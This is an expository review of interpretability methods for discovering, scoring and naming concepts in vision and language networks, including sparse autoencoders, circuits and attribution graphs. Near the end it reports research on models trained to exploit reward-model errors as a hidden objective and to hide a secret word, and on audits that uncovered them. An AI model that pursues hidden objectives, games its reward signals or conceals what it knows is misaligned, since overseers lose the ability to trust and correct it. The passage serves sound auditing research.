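The graphs show plausible combinations of concepts. In a GoogLeNet, the class "jay" had separate concepts for blue jays and other jays in the last layer, and these drew on concepts for bird parts, branches and background in the layer before. Across networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 roughly a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two at the end, typically the foreground and the background. K-means started with 25 clusters at every layer, so the peak is close to the largest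 number the method could have returned.

The most practical use of a VCC is tracing a model's mistakes. When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal's group built a VCC for each class, segmented the photograph, and matched each region with the nearest concept from either graph. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts. The background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer to the fourth. In another photograph, of a church misclassified as a vault, the door matched "church" and the area around it matched "vault".

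Kowal's group conclude only that the hood and background "may cause the error". They are right to be cautious, because the nearest concept shows what a region resembles, not whether the region changed the prediction. Covering the hood and rerunning the network would be a simple test.

### Finding concepts in video

VCC uses k-means, and most earlier alternatives used NMF, which can't handle a transformer's negative activations. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) adapted factorisation to video transformers in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, which introduced a method called video transformer concept discovery (VTCD).

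A transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and control how information moves between positions. VTCD looks for concepts in each head separately, using 30 videos. It first clusters each video's activations into about a dozen tubelets, which are connected regions that extend through space and time. One tubelet might follow a hand across several frames. VTCD then averages the activations within each tubelet and factorises the resulting table.

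The factorisation is convex NMF. If $A$ has one tubelet per row, then in the notation used for NMF earlier it solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; G \ge 0} \|A - U\,G^{\mathsf T}A\|_F^2,$$

where each column of $G$ adds up to 1. The concept vectors are the rows of $G^{\mathsf T}A$, so each is a weighted average of real activations. They can contain negative numbers, but the coefficients in $U$ can't. Suppose three tubelets have the activations (−2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Ordinary NMF can't reproduce the −2. Convex NMF can take the first two activations as its concepts and rebuild the third as their sum.

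The drawback is that averaging mixtures gives another mixture, so if two concepts appear only together, in varying proportions, no average of the data can represent either one alone.

### Redundancy, and masking many concepts at once

Removing one concept at a time measures importance reasonably well in convolutional networks, but in transformers it has little effect on the output. Earlier studies of language found that a transformer can lose many of its attention heads and perform almost as well. If several heads carry the same information, the network can still get it from the others when one is removed.

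VTCD's importance score, CRIS (concept randomised importance sampling), therefore masks many concepts at once, across all layers and heads. It draws $K$ random sets of concepts, $C^1, \dots, C^K$. For each set, it blanks out the positions that belong to the masked concepts and measures the network's performance, $D_k$. If $D_0$ is the original performance, the importance of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (D_0 - D_k)\; \mathbb{1}[c_i \in C^k].$$

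The last factor is 1 if the set contains the concept and 0 otherwise, so the score is the sum of the losses from the sets in which the concept was masked. The method used 4,000 sets for most networks and 8,000 for one that converged more slowly.

Suppose a network succeeds if it has either ears or muzzle, and grass makes no difference. Masking each concept with a probability of one half gives eight equally likely sets of masked concepts. The network fails for two of them, the set of ears and muzzle and the set of all three. Ears and muzzle each score 2/8, whereas removing either alone would have given 0. Grass scores 1/8 because it is in one of the two sets. An irrelevant concept's score always includes some failures caused by other concepts in its set. This amount is the same for every concept on average, so it doesn't change the ranking, but a positive CRIS score doesn't mean that a concept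 matters.

The share of concepts to mask depends on how redundant the network is. If ten concepts carry the same information, masking half of all concepts removes all ten about 0.1% of the time, or in around four of 4,000 sets. Masking 90% removes them about 35% of the time. Kowal and Dave's group therefore masks a high percentage. But the score then describes a badly damaged network, which may not rely on the same concepts as the intact one.

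The researchers tested VTCD mainly on TCOW, which tracks objects that disappear behind or inside others, and on VideoMAE, which was trained to recognise actions. They removed concepts from most to least important and recorded the drop in performance, then repeated this in reverse order. In the table, low numbers are better when the most important concepts are removed first, and high numbers are better when the least important are removed first. The random crops are the kind of regions CRAFT uses.

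| Regions and score | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, occlusion | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

This comparison is useful because it changes one step at a time. On VideoMAE, replacing occlusion with CRIS accounted for most of the difference. On TCOW, CRIS helped only slightly, and the tubelets mattered more. Integrated gradients ranked concepts about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. CRIS has some advantage in this test because it estimates importance by removing many concepts together, as the test does.

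VideoMAE's accuracy rose when the group removed up to 70% of the least important concepts. They used this finding to reduce the computation for six classes of video in which something spills. They ranked the attention heads by CRIS on the training videos, removed the lowest-ranked heads, and measured accuracy on separate videos.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
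| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads therefore raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and reduced computation by 33%. This is probably because some heads mainly support other actions, which compete with the spills for the top prediction. If so, the pruned network would probably do worse on the other classes. The table has no row for heads removed at random, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the ranking.

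The networks' important concepts differed in a way that fits their tasks. TCOW's were concentrated in layer 3, where they encode positions and objects, and VideoMAE's were concentrated in layer 6 and layer 12, its last. For the action "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept followed the object until the hand released it, then covered both the object and the container.

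Kowal and Dave's group also searched for concepts that four video networks share, by measuring how much the concepts' regions overlap. They found 40 sets of four concepts with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. But they kept only sets with an overlap above 15%, so the average of those sets had to exceed 15%. The shared concepts still look similar across the networks, and many track single objects, but the two percentages are weak evidence that the concepts are universal.

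### Estimating removal with a gradient

Language models are redundant too, and their dictionaries are much larger than VTCD's. Removing 10,000 active coefficients one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model, so most researchers estimate the effect of each removal instead.

Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the difference between two logits, and treat it as a function of one coefficient $u_j$. For a small change $\delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

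$$m(u_j + \delta) = m(u_j) + \delta\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial u_j^2} + \dots$$

Removing the concept means $\delta = -u_j$. Dropping everything after the first derivative leaves

$$m(u_j) - m(0) \approx u_j\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j}.$$

This is the gradient-input score from image classifiers, used here to estimate the effect of ablation. One forward run and one backward run give the derivatives for all coefficients, replacing the 10,000 runs. The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear in the coefficient. Otherwise the error, roughly half the curvature times the square of the coefficient, may not be small.

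Suppose a model gives a word the probability $1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ equals the concept's coefficient, 6. Removing the concept lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, over 30 times too small. Explaining the logit rather than the probability would avoid this particular error, because the logit is $u$ itself.

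The estimate can also be too large. If $m = \max(u_1, u_2)$ and the coefficients are $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 2.9$, the slope for $u_1$ is 1, so the first concept's estimated importance is 3. Removing that concept lowers the maximum by only 0.1, because the second concept then sets it at 2.9. The gradient doesn't account for this change.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a more general version that compares two texts. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", they run it on "The teacher" and "The teachers". The indirect effect of a coefficient is the change in $m$ when the coefficient takes its value from the second text while the model reads the first. The estimate is the derivative times the difference between the two values. A coefficient that is the same for both texts has an estimated effect of 0, so the comparison picks out concepts that respond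 to singular or plural rather than to teachers in general. The replacement value also comes from a real text, so it is less likely than zero to give an unnatural activation.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem of flat regions by averaging the derivative along the way from one value to the other:

$$\big(u_j - u_j'\big)\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j}\bigg|_{u' + \frac{n}{N}(u - u')}.$$

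Here $u$ contains the original values and $u'$ the replacements. The formula in the paper leaves out the factor $1/N$. With a replacement value of 0 and ten steps, the estimate for the word's probability is 0.57, much closer to the true 0.498 than the earlier 0.015.

If only one coefficient moves, the estimate approaches the true effect of removing it as the number of steps grows. But Marks's group save time by calculating the scores for many coefficients in parallel, which requires moving them together, so each score measures a share of their joint effect. In the example with the maximum, the shares are 3 and 0, which correctly add up to the joint effect of 3, although removing the first concept alone would lower the maximum by only 0.1.

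These errors matter more in some layers than in others. Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model, using 30 texts. The simple gradient was generally good, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate there.

### Sparse feature circuits

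A sparse feature circuit shows how important entries work together by adding the connections between them, as a VCC does, but it uses entries from sparse autoencoders in a language model. Marks's group trained autoencoders on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer of Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many entries as there were units in the activation it was trained on. They kept the entries whose estimated effects passed a threshold, then estimated the effect of each connection between those entries.

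For entries in neighbouring parts of the model, the strength of a connection is the product of three numbers. Suppose an earlier coefficient differs by 2 between the two texts, the later coefficient rises by 0.5 for each unit of the earlier one, and $m$ rises by 3 for each unit of the later one. The connection's strength is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Connections that skip a part of the model need a correction to avoid counting indirect routes twice.

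The reconstruction is never perfect, so the group keep the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one as an extra "error node". Each activation is then exactly the sum of its concepts, the baseline and the error. The error can matter more than its size suggests. In the earlier example, an autoencoder rebuilt the activation (2, 0.2) as (1.9, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.2), with about 1% of the activation's squared length. But if $m$ is the first entry plus five times the second, the concept contributes 1.9 and the error 1.1, more than a third of the total.

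To measure how much a circuit explains, Marks's group set everything outside it to its average value over the data. If $m(C)$ is the average result with circuit $C$, $m(M)$ with the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ with everything set to its average, the faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

They tested four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does" or "do". On average, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 single units were needed to explain half of it. They measured this from the third layer onwards, because early entries often respond to particular words that don't recur in the test sentences.

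This is good evidence that a few entries account for most of the effect, but it is not a fair comparison with single units, because each error node is a whole vector and, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, can't be counted like a unit. They therefore tested circuits without error nodes. Leaving out the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, while leaving out those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, although the errors were only 1 to 15% of the variance. The model evidently uses information that the dictionaries missed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is more favourable to single units, as its title indicates, so dictionaries may not be the only way to obtain small circuits.

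Smaller circuits are easier to read but explain less. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks's group describe a sensible procedure in which some entries detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The procedure may well be correct, but the circuit behind it has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so at that threshold it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

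The entries with the largest effects were also easier to interpret than random ones. Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated random entries at 52.8, the 30 with the largest effects on verb agreement at 62.3, and the top 30 for a task of recognising professions at 81.5. Single units scored between 30 and 36. Many of the top entries for professions detect gendered pronouns and names, which are unusually easy to describe.

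### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, change the dictionary to make the connections simpler. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. Their cross-layer transcoder instead predicts what the model's MLP blocks will add to the residual stream. Each entry reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $u^{\ell'}$ contains the coefficients at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

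$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, u^{\ell'}.$$

One entry can therefore represent a concept that would otherwise need a separate entry at every layer. The group trained transcoders with up to 10 million entries for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a new model that uses the transcoder's entries directly. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test left out easy cases, where the original gave its top token a probability of at least 80%, but the replacement still differs too often to explain the original's individual answers.

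Ameisen's group therefore build a local replacement model for each text. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, and they fix the attention patterns and the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations at the values they had for that text. The only nonlinear step left is each entry's threshold. The local model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

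The input to each entry, before its threshold, is now a plain sum. The contribution from entry $s$ to entry $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = u_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the words of the text, through the entries, to the possible next tokens.

Each connection in the graph measures a contribution's share of an entry's total input, which can differ from the effect of removing that contribution. Suppose three entries contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to a fourth, which has a threshold of 1. The total is 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the fourth entry is active with a value of 1.2. Removing any one of the three contributions switches it off, because even without the smallest, which is only a quarter of the total, the input falls to 0.9.

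These graphs also include error nodes, which have no incoming connections. A graph can therefore show how an error affects later entries and the output, but not what produced it. If an important path runs through an error node, the explanation ends there. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information from one word to another, only what information it moved.

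The main example is the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through entries that promote the word's first letter to entries that promote "DAG". Other entries activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen's group suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, which the method cannot detect.

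An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short text. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes. To check the result, the group strengthen or weaken entries in the original model and see whether other entries and the output change as the graph predicts. They report general agreement with some deviations. This check is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, and only an intervention on the original can show that the same mechanism exists there. Anyone can use the public library *circuit-tracer* to build such graphs and run the interventions on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release, says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

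### Why the strongest inputs don't show the effect

Researchers often judge an entry's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often those texts also reveal the entry's effect on the output.

They began with the logit lens, which multiplies an entry's concept vector by the model's final weights as if no layers came in between. This gives a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the 20 highest are the tokens that the entry should promote. They then defined two scores:

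- **The input score** is the share of the tokens that activate the entry most strongly that are also among these 20.
- **The output score** measures whether the entry really promotes them. The group gave the model the neutral text "In my experience," and strengthened the entry by ten times the largest coefficient present. They then looked at the best-placed of the 20 tokens.

If that token has the probability $p$ and the rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the group calculate

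$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

The output score is $P$ after strengthening the entry minus $P$ before. A token at rank 1 with a probability of 0.8 has a $P$ of almost exactly 0.8, while a token ranked in the middle of the vocabulary has its already tiny probability halved.

Arad's group applied both scores to 100 random entries from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Entries rarely scored high on both, and those in the middle layers usually scored low on both.

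For example, an entry in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". An entry in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Its input score was 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activated it most were among the words it promoted. Someone who looked only at those tokens would probably not have linked the entry to hair.

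The distinction makes sense because early layers mostly process the words the model has read and late layers prepare to predict the next one. An entry that predicts "hair" should be active on tokens that come before it, such as "her" or "long".

The group then strengthened entries while the model wrote short texts and counted how many of the 20 tokens appeared. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only entries with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1 to 1.4, while random selections of the same size made no significant difference. Late layers generally do better, but selection also helped within them, raising the average from about 0.8 to the same range.

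This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering models towards a concept, gives a more independent check. At layer 20 of the larger model, entries with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546, compared with 0.293 for all entries, a gain of 86%. At layer 31 the gain was 21%, from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they compare their selected entries with the benchmark's published results rather than with their own results for all entries.

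An entry can be important despite a low output score, because the score detects only whether the entry directly promotes particular tokens. An entry in a middle layer may matter because later entries depend on it. In the attribution graph for "DAG", the entries that respond to an acronym affect the answer without standing for any one word. The score also describes what happens when an entry becomes much stronger than usual, so an entry can score highly and still play no part in a given answer because it was inactive when the model produced it.

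## Naming discovered concepts and putting them to use (2024 to 2026)

Extraction doesn't use words, so discovered concepts have no names. Mislabeling every entry in a sparse autoencoder would not change how well it reconstructs activations. A name is a hypothesis added afterwards, and it can describe the inputs that activate a concept without describing the concept's effect. For example, a name based on the words that most activated Gemma 2's "hair" entry would not have described what the entry does.

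When people named ACE's clusters from the strongest examples, only about half of them chose the same word. Large dictionaries also have too many entries for people to name, so researchers now mostly use other models to name them.

### Matching a vector to a word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Its training places a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. Rao's group trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the image encoder, without using any captions. They then compared each dictionary vector $v_j$ with the text vectors $e_t$ of the 20,000 most common English words and chose the closest:

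$$\mathrm{name}(j) = \arg\max_{t}\, \cos(v_j, e_t).$$

Rebuilding an activation from this entry alone gives a multiple of $v_j$, so the chosen word is in effect CLIP's best one-word caption for an image containing only this concept.

Suppose one entry for arch bridges has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and another for suspension bridges has (0.6, 0.8). If the word "bridge" lies at (0.71, 0.71), its cosine with both is 0.99, so they get the same name. Without that word, the first entry might be named "Prague", at (1, 0), and the second "Lisbon", at (0, 1). Rao's group got these names when they removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, presumably because each city has a famous bridge of that type. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" gave both entries better names. Naming therefore still depends on a list of words, even though the concepts are extracted without one.

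The formula assigns a word even to entries that have no clear meaning. A low cosine similarity between an entry's vector and its assigned word is a partial warning of this. In a user study, people found the images that most strongly activated an entry less consistent when this similarity was lower. They still rated the autoencoder's entries as clearly more consistent than CLIP's single units, and the names as more accurate.

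Rao's group then trained linear classifiers that use only the coefficients of the named concepts. With a ResNet50 version of CLIP, the classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's output. Some of the explanations are odd. For example, the classifier labelled one photograph of a junkyard correctly partly because of the concept "toaster", which Rao's group attribute to the junkyard's corroded surfaces.

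A better test of the names is whether people can use them to repair a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on photographs in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. They kept or removed the bird-related concepts.

| Concepts used | Land birds on water | Water birds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
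| All | 71.3% | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Only bird concepts | 86.6% | 71.3% | 89.4% |
| No bird concepts | 28.5% | 28.8% | 60.8% |

This selection would hardly have worked if most of the labels had been wrong. However, the result applies to a new linear classifier, whose weights show how it uses each concept. It doesn't show how CLIP itself uses the concepts. The naming method also needs a model that places text and images in the same space, which most networks don't do.

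### Descriptions written by a language model

The usual way to name concepts in language models comes from OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a unit or dictionary entry and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". A second language model, the simulator, reads the description and new text and predicts the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

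If an entry's coefficients on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8 and 8, the correlation is 0.90. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 4 would get the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this approach and reports that the original scores were very low. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL reached 0.8. The scores were low partly because some units respond to several unrelated things, and no short description fits such a unit.

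The survey sorts the tests of descriptions into five families:

- **Simulation** measures how well a model can predict activations from the description, either as numbers or as a choice between active and inactive.
- **Input-based tests** collect texts that fit the description and texts that don't, and check whether the entry separates them.
- **Output-based tests** strengthen or suppress the entry and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.
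- **Semantic similarity** compares the description with a known correct label.
- **Human judgement** covers accuracy, clarity and usefulness.

Descriptions based on an entry's strongest examples tend to be too broad. Suppose an entry responds to music of the 1980s but is described as "references to the 1980s". If 100 passages mention the 1980s and the entry is active on 40 of them, the description is only 40% pure. If the entry is active on 50 passages in all, the description covers 80% of them. Changing it to "references to dates" would raise coverage and lower purity further, so a test that measures only coverage gives broader descriptions higher scores.

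A simulation score can be misleadingly high because the simulator is good at guessing patterns, or misleadingly low because it misread a good description. Feldhus and Kopf also note that changing the prompt or the describing model can change the description. They suspect that describing models find simple concepts, such as names of cities, easier to describe than relations, such as a verb agreeing with its subject. A single description may not be enough for some units, which seem to represent different things at different activation strengths.

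Output-based tests are the most rigorous according to the survey, but most automatic scores still measure only correlation with the inputs. This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a model does with a concept.

### Testing explanations on a simulated reader

Even an accurate description may not help anyone. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests extraction, importance scores and names together, by checking whether they help a reader predict a classifier's answers. The CRAFT study had done this with people. ConSim uses a language model instead, so running 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini cost about seven dollars.

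Each experiment has three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task, and possibly a list of concepts with their importance for each class.
2. The reader sees about 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and possibly the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. The reader predicts the classifier's answers for about 20 new texts, without any explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the 40 texts are ones the classifier got wrong, so that a reader can't score well just by solving the task.

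Poché's group used five versions of three language models and four collections of texts, including film reviews and short biographies labelled by profession. They extracted concepts at the penultimate layer, for all classes together, and scored each concept's importance with gradient-input, one of the methods that are optimal at that layer. They named each concept by the five words that activate it most. As an alternative, they had OpenAI's o1 propose labels with example sentences, and gave each concept the label whose sentences activated it most.

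The methods included independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which is close to PCA without subtracting the average. The table ranks the methods by how many others each one beat in matched experiments. The Gemini experiments cover fewer conditions.

| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
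|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ICA | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Single units as concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 6 |

NMF ranked first with all three readers, although it works only for the two classifiers that Poché's group had modified to produce non-negative activations. PCA did badly, as it had when people tried to recognise its concepts. The autoencoder was an early design, so newer ones may rank higher. The five-word names beat o1's labels, which did worse than no explanation on half of the collections.

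However, the explanations helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the real class names with labels such as "Class_0". When the reader could see the real names, explanations made no clear difference, and the group suspected that GPT-4o-mini was solving the task without using the concepts.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this with newer readers and more collections, and found broadly the same ranking and the same problem. When class names were visible, concepts gave small gains for three of the four readers and none for Llama 3.1 8B. On several collections, readers that saw only the task and the class names already scored above 0.7. A reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, because the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. To score 0.7, a reader must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors.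 These readers did so without any information about the classifier, presumably because some texts mislead both the readers and the classifier.

The content of the concepts also had surprisingly little effect on the scores. For a classifier that separates dentists, physicians and surgeons, the autoencoder's concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's concept included words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and counted against the dentist class. Both methods still scored an average of 0.712.

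Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut, but the reader can still use the concepts to work out which profession each label stands for. The follow-up added a baseline in which each concept is the name of the predicted class, so the reader learns that "Class_0" goes with "surgeon". This explains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method when the class names were hidden. The finding casts doubt on ConSim's main ranking. In the example prompt in the ConSim paper, one NMF concept consists of "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", and another of words for nurses. NMF may therefore have won partly because its concepts resemble the classes.

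Explanations helped most on a collection of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the reader can't solve the task easily and the classifier makes many errors. The simulated readers in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may use explanations better.

### HARP: searching passages instead of training a dictionary

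A description usually comes from passages that activate an entry, so it may be possible to go straight to the passages and skip the dictionary. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, do this with HARP (hypothesis-driven agentic retrieval and probing). They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million activations from one layer, each with the surrounding text. A language model with access to this database and some tools for vector arithmetic then analyses a new activation $a$, without seeing the text that produced it:

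1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to $a$ and reads their passages. The search subtracts the average activation and ignores the directions in which activations vary most, since these would otherwise return generic matches.
2. It proposes a theme that the passages share, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, sometimes subtracting the average of counterexamples, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a concept vector $v$.
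4. It removes this direction from the activation, which leaves $a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$.
5. It searches again with $a'$. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

Each concept therefore has a name as soon as HARP finds it. But if the retrieved passages mix concepts, the vector does too. Suppose an activation (3, 2) is three parts "songs" (1, 0) and two parts "sales charts" (0, 1). If the search returns passages about songs alone, removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), and HARP finds "sales charts" next. If it returns passages that mix the two, with an average direction of (0.8, 0.6), removing that direction leaves only (0.12, −0.16), and HARP would miss "sales charts".

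Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two methods that require training. One was a Gemma Scope autoencoder, with a language model summarising the descriptions of the active entries. The other was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. Each method named five concepts from the average activation of a passage. The passages were 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress (BILLS) and 200 short Wikipedia texts (WIKI).

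A language model then rated each list on how many of the passage's main concepts it covered and how important its concepts were, using either the passage itself or concepts written by people as the standard. HARP scored highest on both measures, under both standards, for both collections. Balasubramanian and Feizi report coverage gains of 1.9 and 1.6 times over competing methods. Near-duplicates made up 24% of the oracle's concepts on BILLS and 31% on WIKI.

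A concept scores high for "importance" if the passage is largely about it, even if removing it from the activation would change nothing that Gemma writes. The judge doesn't use Gemma, so an ordinary summary of the passage would probably score very well. The comparison shows that HARP is good at recovering the topic of a text from an activation, but it doesn't show which concepts the model uses.

Two details also favour HARP. Its first database contained few legal texts and worked poorly on BILLS, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal texts that did not overlap with the test passages. HARP can be extended this way without the retraining a dictionary would need, which is a real advantage, but only HARP got this adjustment. Balasubramanian and Feizi also attribute the autoencoder's lower importance scores to its generic and vague descriptions, so the result may reflect poor names as much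 as a poor dictionary.

Another of their tests supports this, using ten concepts from a benchmark that defines each concept by the automatic description of an autoencoder entry. The test measured the chance that a text expressing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't. This was only 0.704 for the entry that the description came from, compared with 0.877 for the oracle and 0.892 for a direction that HARP built from sentences written to fit the description. The descriptions predicted their own entries poorly, so they can't be good accounts of them.

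The benchmark also tests how each direction affects the model's output. Balasubramanian and Feizi added each direction to Gemma's activations while it generated text. HARP's directions scored 0.20 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, and the autoencoder's scored 0.02. HARP's directions clearly have more effect on what the model writes, but both scores are low.

HARP had mixed results at uncovering secrets that models have learned to hide, despite the abstract's claim that it wins here too. For 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and the autoencoder 51%. HARP came first on a second task, inferring which gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

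### Findings that nobody had listed

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use concept discovery to study texts rather than the network that reads them. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps. First, an autoencoder turns each document's vector into a few active entries. Next, a statistical model selects the entries that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model describes how texts that strongly activate an entry differ from texts that don't activate it. This use fits the argument in *Position* that autoencoders are suited to finding concepts that aren't known beforehand.

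*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses dictionary entries in a similar way to compare chatbots. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail far more often than GPT-5. Another was that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a Qwen3 model. A researcher with a checklist of topics and opinions could easily have missed these differences.

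Discovery produces only candidates, which still need to be tested. If a dictionary has 10,000 entries and none is related to the outcome, about 500 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines this kind of search with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. An entry may also predict an outcome only because both depend on something else, such as the year. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by letting researchers specify such variables before the selection step. Each entry's description needs a separate check, because the statistics apply to the entry and not to the words a language model chose for it.

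*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) doesn't need to name its concepts afterwards because they start as words. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP scores each description by how much better it matches that image than other images, and training makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the high-scoring ones. In photographs of skin lesions, the resulting concepts included coloured calibration patches, which appear beside harmless lesions. After Xiang and colleagues removed the training images with patches and retrained a classifier, the rate of errors that patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

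The method rediscovered patches that earlier research had described, without using a list that included them. The concepts describe images rather than a network's activations. Only the errors on malignant lesions showed that the classifier relied on the patches, and the remaining 59.9% shows that filtering did not solve the problem.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models (networks that score answers during training) would rate highly, including exploiting those models' errors. Four teams who did not know about this objective then searched for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the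 model questions, did not find it.

An autoencoder can help investigators decide where to look in such an audit by showing that a concept is active where nobody would expect it. But the successful teams could also read the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. An active concept related to reward models wouldn't alone establish the model's objective, since a model can represent a subject without acting on it. Establishing the objective also required evidence from the model's behaviour, including its use of supposed reward-model preferences that its training had never rewarded.

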